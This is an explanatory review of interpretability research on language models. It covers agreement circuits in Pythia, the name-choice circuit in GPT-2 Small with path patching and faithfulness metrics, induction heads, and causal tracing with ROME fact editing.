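The circuit also worked with new vocabulary. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run". It stayed between 81% and 88% when the sentences had an added adjective, a longer distracting phrase or an opening such as "At the office". This is good evidence that the circuit handles agreement in general, not just a few memorised combinations of nouns and verbs.

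The circuit did much worse when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and the model still slightly preferred the original verb after the intervention. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end may work only directly after a noun phrase. That can't be the full explanation, because the circuit works well on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb.

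A second failure occurred when the team copied the circuit's values from a sentence with no distractor into a longer one. Sufficiency was only 53% to 59%, though copying in the opposite direction worked well. This may be because the subject in a sentence with no distractor, such as "The guards", is also the last position, so the number doesn't have to move between words.

### The main head changes during training

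Pythia models learn agreement early. After 512 training steps, they always preferred singular verbs, and all got less than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b got 99.0% right and the median Pythia-410m seed got 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%. Pythia-1b's remaining errors came from sentences where a distracting noun differed in number from the subject. People make similar mistakes, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that the models' errors may reflect specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule for agreement.

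The mechanism kept changing after the behaviour had settled. The table gives the lower of necessity and sufficiency for the three most important heads in Pythia-1b.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
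| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 (end) | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

As the heads changed, so did the paths through which the neurons acted. Yao and colleagues used a form of path patching to measure how much of each important neuron's effect passes through a given head. Early on, most of the effects passed through head 7 of layer 15. Many neurons then worked through both that head and head 7 of layer 13 for a time, before working mainly through the layer 13 head.

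The number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency also fell over training. In Pythia-1b, it was about 555 at step 2,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end. All ten seeds of Pythia-410m also finished with fewer than they had at step 2,000. In one seed, the number jumped from 35 back up to 255 after a sudden setback in training that also lowered its agreement accuracy.

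The leading head changed in six of the ten Pythia-410m seeds. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three seeds, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. Yao and colleagues suspect that a broad early solution helps the model form a smaller, more specialised one, but they haven't tested this. Their results mean that a claim about what a particular head does may apply only to one saved copy of a model, even if every copy gives the same answers.

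### What the circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues made several choices by hand and don't claim to have found the complete mechanism. They added some neurons that a separate method picked out, which gave them 21 candidates, and then dropped the three whose removal had the least effect. They also left out the neurons at the preposition and head 2 of layer 15, which still carries a weaker signal at the end of training.

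Another search could produce a different circuit that works about as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement from five models, using different words and repeated samples. The circuits' connections differed considerably, even between samples of the same kind, but on average the circuits kept about 90% or more of the models' accuracy. However, all 18 neurons in the Pythia-1b circuit ranked in the top 35 under three scoring methods, so the choice of neurons is not arbitrary, though other sets might also work well.

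The circuit also starts after the number feature has probably formed. Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP layer, layer 0, because averaging out its output at the subject typically cut the probability of the correct verb by more than half. The same intervention at layer 5 made almost no difference. They suggest that layer 0 may build the number feature that the ten neurons then strengthen. The test can't confirm this, since later layers may depend on layer 0 for everything about the noun, including its number. Some of the information is available even earlier, because "key" and "keys" are separate tokens with different starting vectors.

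### Agreement in 29 languages

The Spanish result in Gemma raised the possibility that models use the same heads for agreement in many languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 29 languages, using six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in the forms tested. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it doesn't, and in English it changes only in the third-person singular, as in "she speaks".

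Gidi and colleagues gave the model prompts containing a verb, a request for its present tense and a pronoun. The Spanish verb "meter" (to put), for example, becomes "meto" after "yo" (I) and "metes" after "tú" (you). They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, here "o" and "es", so that the model had only the ending left to predict. They also dropped prompts that the model got wrong.

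To test a head, they patched its output from the "tú" prompt into the "yo" prompt and measured how far the model's preference moved from "o" towards "es":

recovery = (patched difference − original difference) / (target difference − original difference)

Each difference is the logit of "es" minus the logit of "o", and the target difference comes from the "tú" prompt. The fraction has the same form as sufficiency in Yao and colleagues' work, but uses logits instead of log probabilities. Repeating the test for every head shows which heads matter in that language.

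Gidi and colleagues compared these maps between languages within the same model. Among languages whose verbs change form, the average correlation was 0.59, where 1 means that the same heads matter in the same proportions. It ranged from about 0.50 for switching from "they" to "we" to 0.69 for switching from "I" to "you". These figures suggest considerable sharing, but individual language pairs varied widely. The comparison also ignores signs, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another still counts as a match.

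The fraction can't be calculated for Swedish, where "talar" (speak) stays the same for every person. For comparisons that include such languages, the team measured only how much patching raised the logit of the correct token. On this measure, languages whose verbs change with person resembled each other more than they resembled the four whose verbs don't. Part of this contrast may be noise, because patching has less to restore when both pronouns lead to the same verb form, and the map may then be less reliable.

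English belongs to both groups, depending on the pronoun. When one of the two prompts being compared used "he", and so needed a verb ending, the English maps moved closer to those of languages with changing verbs. This happened in all six models, though the shift was small in some. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether the model has to work out an ending than on which language it is processing. The English result fits that explanation better than one based on language families, since the language stays the same and only the grammar of the prompt changes.

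They also examined where the 20 most important heads attended. In languages where verbs change form, these heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the others. When the same head was important in two languages, it divided its attention very similarly in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the team used only three categories (the pronoun, the verb's basic form and everything else), and the last took more than two thirds of the attention on average.

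As the BLOOM model trained, the maps for different languages generally became more alike, so at least some of the sharing developed after training had begun. The study covers only attention heads, so it doesn't show whether languages also share the neurons that turn the signal into a verb ending. Its prompts also put the pronoun directly before the verb. Finlayson and colleagues found different patterns in GPT-2 for verbs next to their subjects and verbs separated from them, so the heads that languages share in these prompts may not be the ones that carry number across a phrase like "to the cabinet".

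## How heads work in sequence: choosing the right name in GPT-2

The agreement head in Pythia-1b gets part of its information from a preposition, where earlier heads have copied it. Other tasks need longer chains of heads. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to detect that John appears twice and then choose Mary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this choice in GPT-2 Small through several layers of attention heads. Most of these heads depend on what earlier heads wrote.

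### How one head uses another's output

A later head has three inputs that an earlier head can change, and Elhage and colleagues name a kind of composition after each:

- Query composition: the earlier head writes at the position where the later head is working, which changes what the later head looks for.
- Key composition: the earlier head writes at a position that the later head can read, which changes how well that position matches the query.
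- Value composition: the earlier head writes at a position that the later head reads, which changes what the later head copies from there.

Query and key composition change the later head's attention pattern. Value composition doesn't change the pattern, so two heads linked this way act like one head with its own pattern and OV circuit. Suppose one head copies from "Paris" to "capital" with a weight of 0.5, and a later head copies from "capital" to "of" with a weight of 0.8. Together they move information from "Paris" to "of" with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even if no head at "of" attends to "Paris".

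### Induction heads

The smallest well-understood example of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers, where they work as follows:

1. At B, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and records that it was A.
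2. At the second A, the induction head looks for a position with this record. It finds B, by key composition.
3. Its OV circuit copies B, which becomes the more likely next token.

The record describes the token one place back, so when the head searches for A, it finds the token that followed A. This works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together does not help. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token and has almost no effect.

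Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, followed the same steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They split the vector at each position into features and wrote a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from the reading position and one from the position being read. The largest terms in the sum show why the score is high.

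At "Sally", the largest terms pair a feature for first names with a feature for titles, active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads involved copy "Aunt" to "Sally", which then carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", later heads score names highly, especially those of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. The match is looser than in the two-layer model, an early sign of the fuzzy induction that appears on ordinary text.

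To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed only the aunt-or-uncle feature's effect at "Sally" on attention scores, in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. Their analysis leaves out word order, which probably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

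### Tracing a choice between two names

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification. They built prompts from 15 sentence templates that contain two names and then repeat one of them. The correct answer is the name that isn't repeated. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of more than 100,000 prompts. The average difference was 3.56 logits, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

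They worked backwards from the answer, first looking for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads. They introduced path patching for this search:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with one head's output taken from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLP layers respond.
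3. Save what the component under study, such as the query of a later head, receives in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, replace only that input with the saved one, and measure the change in the logit difference.

The search produced 26 heads of seven types. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Type | Heads | Works at | Mainly reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
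| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | The previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the name appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the name appeared before |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last "to" | Second "John" | A signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
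| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last "to" | "Mary" | The opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last "to" | Varies | Names, mainly when the name movers are missing |

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

Information that "John" is repeated reaches the second "John" by two routes. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which first mark "went" as the word after "John". The induction heads then find that mark by key composition. In ordinary text, an induction head at this point would make "went" more likely. Here, later heads use its output as a sign that the name is a repeat and as a pointer to its first mention. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode this pointer.

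The S-inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the repeated name, work at the last "to" and give about half of their attention to the second "John". They copy what the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote there (value composition), and their output then changes the name movers' queries (query composition). When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output along the path to those queries, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

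The name movers give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These OV circuits would therefore copy "John" just as well, and the preference for "Mary" comes from where the heads attend.

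The S-inhibition heads send two signals. One identifies the repeated name, and the other indicates its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by copying in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference started at 3.55 in this experiment. It fell to 1.77 when they inverted only the name signal, to −0.99 when they inverted only the position signal, and to −3.16 when they inverted both. A simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

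logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 originally and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name. The position signal seems to originate in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

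### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal encodes. Adding text at the start of the prompt made no difference, so it isn't the word's absolute position, and they expected it to be the distance between the two mentions of the name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 Small, then removed the features of layer 5 one at a time. Three of them noticeably affected the choice of name. All three were active on repeated words, but they differed in whether the word had first appeared before or after "and".

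They then tested this idea without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed all the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. In the other set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%. This is strong evidence that the signal encodes neither absolute position nor the distance between the mentions. But all of the original templates join the two names with "and", so the signal may be different in sentences that introduce people separately.

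Kissane and colleagues also used the autoencoders to find a possible reason why GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that look redundant. Head 5.5, which belongs to the name circuit, responds when one token matches, while head 5.1 mostly responds only when at least two match, such as when completing "A B C ... A B" with C. They checked this on real text by replacing one token to shorten the longer match to a single token. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43.

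### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. The first, faithfulness, is whether the circuit can do the task alone. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value. They left the MLP layers running normally. The model needs these layers, since removing either the first one or all the later ones together made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

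A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. High faithfulness therefore cannot show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with just one of them would still match the full model closely.

Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads:

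incompleteness = | circuit's logit difference without set K − model's logit difference without set K |

This gap should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. It was small for random sets and for whole types of heads, but a search for sets that made it large found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. One of the worst sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not explain these sets, so the model must have ways of choosing the name that their account leaves out.

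The last criterion, minimality, requires each head to matter once some set of other heads is removed. Every head passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. For example, heads 9.0 and 11.9 each changed the difference by just 0.04 after the name movers and negative heads had been removed.

The circuit led to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned the already repeated name instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

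Other tests identify far fewer heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task and found that three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough. The threshold was 0.9 on the paper's measure, and no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. In five models of the same size trained from different random seeds, two or three heads met a stricter threshold.

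Schiffman looked for small sets of directions in the running vector that control which name the model chooses. The search covered two positions, the second mention of the name and the last position. In GPT-2 Small, removing only the directions at the second mention reduced the model almost to guessing. This fits a circuit in which all information about the repetition passes through that word. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, Schiffman had to remove the directions at both positions when using the smallest sets.

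### Scores that depend on the ablation

The figure of 87% also depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

- Cutting individual connections between components, instead of replacing whole outputs, gave much higher scores.
- Replacing outputs with values from another prompt, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
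- Replacing outputs at every word, without keeping each head active at its own position in the circuit, also gave lower scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

Wang and colleagues describe which head feeds which and at which words, so cutting connections at specific words matches their hypothesis most closely. On that test, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the names more strongly than the full model did. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit can therefore behave quite unlike the model on many prompts even when the average is near 87%.

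Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing outputs with their average over similar prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Setting outputs to zero removes that information, so the circuit also needs the heads that supply it. Neither test is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

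### Heads that compensate and heads that oppose

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the correct name. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Four of them behave much like name movers even in the intact model, two read both names equally, and the last two mostly read the repeated name. The team guessed that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

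Standard ablation easily misses the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. This ranking separated the eight backup heads from the others with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the score to 0.94.

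A change in the two negative heads, which normally work against the correct name, accounted for 39% of the compensation. Removing both from the circuit raised its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads hedge the model's predictions, reducing the loss from its mistakes in training. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more specific account, in which the heads lower the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict and that appears in the prompt. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less. The backup heads work by a different mechanism, since they have little negative effect in the intact model.

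*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether heads like these respond to damage. Its experiments swap the outputs of two name movers between paired prompts, in amounts from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap, and measure how later heads change. The swap can affect ten of the circuit's heads, in layers 10 and 11. It can't affect ten others, in layer 8 and earlier, so these serve as a comparison group. The paper argues that later heads counteract the name movers and only seem to repair the damage. On this view, removing a name mover's output leaves later heads with less to counteract, and their weaker opposition looks like repair. "Backup" may therefore be a misleading name for some of them.

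### The narrow channels between heads

Identifying the heads in a circuit does not show what information passes between them. The running vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, but where a head attends may depend on only a small part of it. *Talking Heads* (2024) found one case of query composition and one of value composition that used only one or two dimensions, but found no such case for key composition. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) showed that similar low-dimensional signals affect GPT-2's performance on the name task.

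Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, turned this idea into a tracing method, which they call ACC++, after "attention-causal communication". It starts from a standard way of splitting a head's QK circuit into pairs of directions:

score = Σₖ σₖ × (xᵢ · uₖ) × (vₖ · xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at the position the head writes to, xⱼ is the vector at the position it reads from, and σₖ is the strength of the k-th pair of directions, uₖ and vₖ. An earlier component can raise the score by writing along uₖ at the first position or along vₖ at the second. The method ranks these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight and subtracts the largest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. It then does the same for the heads that supplied those contributions. This takes one run of the model on one prompt, whereas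 path patching needs many runs and a second set of prompts.

Most of the signals it found used just one direction, like the number signal in Pythia-1b's agreement head. A typical trace of the name task in GPT-2 Small had 85 components, counted separately at each word, and 154 connections. When Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals from the running model, its performance on the task often changed, although the vectors barely did.

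The method traces each prompt separately, so it can reveal differences that a circuit averaged over many prompts hides. In GPT-2 Small, the traces fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. Name mover 9.9 took part in both but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the same feature at the last "to", and head 9.9 matches it to the one at "Kelly". This is closer to selecting the right name than to suppressing the wrong one, and it agrees with the earlier finding about "and". When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

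The grouping was different in Pythia-160M, where it depended more on the wording of the template. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same heads, but some of the signals between them were specific to a language. So although studies of verb agreement have found the same important heads in two languages, that doesn't establish that the heads exchange the same information in both.

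Some of these connections are also visible in the model's weights, without any prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) calculated how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. The strongest overlaps included those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6, and from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction heads. For value composition, the strongest overlaps included almost no known pairs, so the weights alone would not have revealed the whole circuit.

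The labels in the ACC++ traces are less certain than the connections. One language model wrote the labels and another judged them. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed the team's statistical test for being interpretable, and only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. That limitation matters more for a prompt like "Paris is the capital of", where the answer isn't in the text and the model has to supply it from its weights.

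## How facts are loaded onto the subject

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts that aren't in the prompt. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

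Later work broadly supports this account of where facts accumulate. It also shows that recalling one fact usually takes several layers, which makes it puzzling that editing a single layer can change which fact the model recalls.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the method works on this prompt as follows:

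1. Run the model normally and save the vector at every token and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The probability of "Seattle" drops, because the noise hides which landmark the prompt is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector, such as the one at the last subject token in layer 15. Let the model compute everything after it as usual.

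The effect of the restored vector is the probability it brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Repeating the last step for every token and layer produces a map of the places that carry the fact. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, in layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop.

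They then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position, where restoring it around layer 32 recovered about 8 points. An effect at the last position was expected, since the model makes its prediction there, but the strong effect at the subject, many layers earlier, was new.

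A further test by Meng and colleagues supported the role of the MLP layers. They restored a vector at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept it, evidently because they already contained what the middle MLP layers add. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead made no comparable difference.

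Some subjects don't fit the averages. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows". The results also depend on how researchers hide the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the noise method is very sensitive to the amount of noise and has largely fallen out of use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced the noise with a different subject and got substantially different results for which MLP layers matter.

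Wording can move the peak too. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. The general pattern is more stable, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced it in Gemma-2-2B, where the MLPs stood out most in layers 3 to 10. Causal tracing is therefore better evidence for a region of the model than for a particular layer.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

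If a middle MLP layer stores facts, changing its weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a lookup table. The key k is the layer's expanded vector at the last subject token, and the value v is the layer's output there. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key, k*, produces that value:

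new W = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

The new matrix maps k* exactly to v*. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change to other stored facts small.

In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one after almost every edit, and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still the more probable one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over best to new wordings when they were made at the last subject token around layer 18, close to the region that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the layers in this region store the facts.

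That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. Editing methods usually target layers 4 to 9 of this model, and edits there worked even on the many facts that tracing placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Their main score measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, where the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. Across the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing results increased this to 94.8%.

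Scores so close to 100% leave little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and with scores based on reworded prompts, so the high scores can't be the whole explanation. They also tried to make editing more like tracing by training the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

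Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that editing one layer can override what the others add. They still think tracing has been useful, because it drew attention to the last subject token, where edits work better on average than at other tokens.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* offers a different explanation, in which an edit works through a part of the model that is normally inactive. The 2023 paper illustrates this with a small network that turns an input x into three numbers and then into an output:

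(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Here h₁ never affects the output and h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries the input. Suppose a researcher patches the sum of h₁ and h₂, replacing it with its value from a run on another input, x′, and splitting the change equally between the two numbers. This sets h₂ to (x′ − x)/2 and changes the output to x′, so the patch succeeds completely even though the network never normally uses h₂.

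The paper found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer did not reduce it. A rank-one edit could work the same way, in which case its success would be poor evidence that the edited layer had stored the fact.

Part of the mismatch may also come from causal tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that it tends to select components that extract a fact for the answer and gives less weight to those that look the fact up.

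The size of the mismatch varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In LLaDA, editing worked best in the layers where tracing effects were largest, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits still worked well in later layers where tracing effects had faded.

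### Joining the tokens of a name

To recall facts about Michael Jordan, a model must first combine two tokens, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" identifies him alone. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, studied this step in Pythia 2.8B. The prompts covered 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could recall, and ended in phrases such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

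To see when the sport becomes available, they built a simple classifier from the weights of an attention head that reads the athlete's name. By layer 6, the classifier could identify the sport from the vector at the last name token with about 90% accuracy. It did almost as well when the prompt contained only a start marker and the name. The model therefore loads the sport even when no earlier text makes it relevant, just as it would have to load facts about Paris when a sentence begins with that word.

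Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings information from the earlier name tokens to the last one, and removing it in either layer ruined the lookup. Replacing attention outputs with their averages from layer 2 onward did little harm. When Nanda and colleagues combined that change with the prompts that contained only a name, the classifier still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6, compared with about a third for guessing. Most of the lookup therefore happens in MLP layers 2 to 6, after attention has gathered the name. For a one-token subject such as "Paris", the model doesn't need to gather the name, but it still has to look up the facts.

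For two-token names, the gathered vector is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. A sum alone can't identify the person. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same total as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so a linear classifier that scores the two real players highly must also give a high score to at least one of the invented names. The MLP layers can solve this because they are nonlinear. In the simplest case, a neuron computes:

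max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1)

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised model in which a neuron that responds to a pair of names triggers the stored facts. If each name counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the neuron is active only when both are present. The first matrix of an MLP layer detects the combination, and the second adds attributes such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls".

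Nanda and colleagues found that Pythia's lookup is more complicated. Cutting the connections between MLP layers, especially those from layer 2, clearly reduced performance, so later layers must build on what earlier ones compute. They also removed neurons one at a time, checked nine facts about Michael Jordan, and found that different neurons mattered for different facts. One neuron in layer 5 responded systematically to baseball players, but the team says they mostly failed to explain the lookup in terms of individual neurons.

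*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split between attention and MLP layers in a model that fills in masked words. Restoring attention in layer 0 recovered 0.24 on the paper's scale, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.78, and restoring both recovered 0.94. Restoring any single MLP layer recovered no more than about 0.03.

### The layers that one fact needs

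*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the answer. It tests Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 correctly answered prompts each. Its running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

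The first step is to find the layer at which the subject is ready. An operation called lock copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all later layers, so the subject isn't processed any further. The end point for this fact is the earliest layer at which the subject can be locked and the model still answers "German".

Some layers before the end point may be unnecessary. An operation called isolate tests this with a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". It passes Merkel's vectors only through a chosen list of layers, called a path. Each layer on the path receives the output of the previous layer on the path, while the layers in between receive Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need Merkel's information in those in-between layers.

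Testing every combination of layers would take too long, so Hochman and colleagues use a greedy search:

1. Start from Merkel's vectors before any layer has processed them.
2. Jump to the highest layer that still lets the model answer "German", and add that layer to the path.
3. Repeat from that layer's output until the search reaches the end point or the subject is ready earlier.

In one illustration, the end point is layer 9. Jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump reaches layer 8.

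They also ran the search without the end-point limit to see whether later layers could do the same work. This often produced an alternative path. The average path lengths below count the starting vectors as one step.

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
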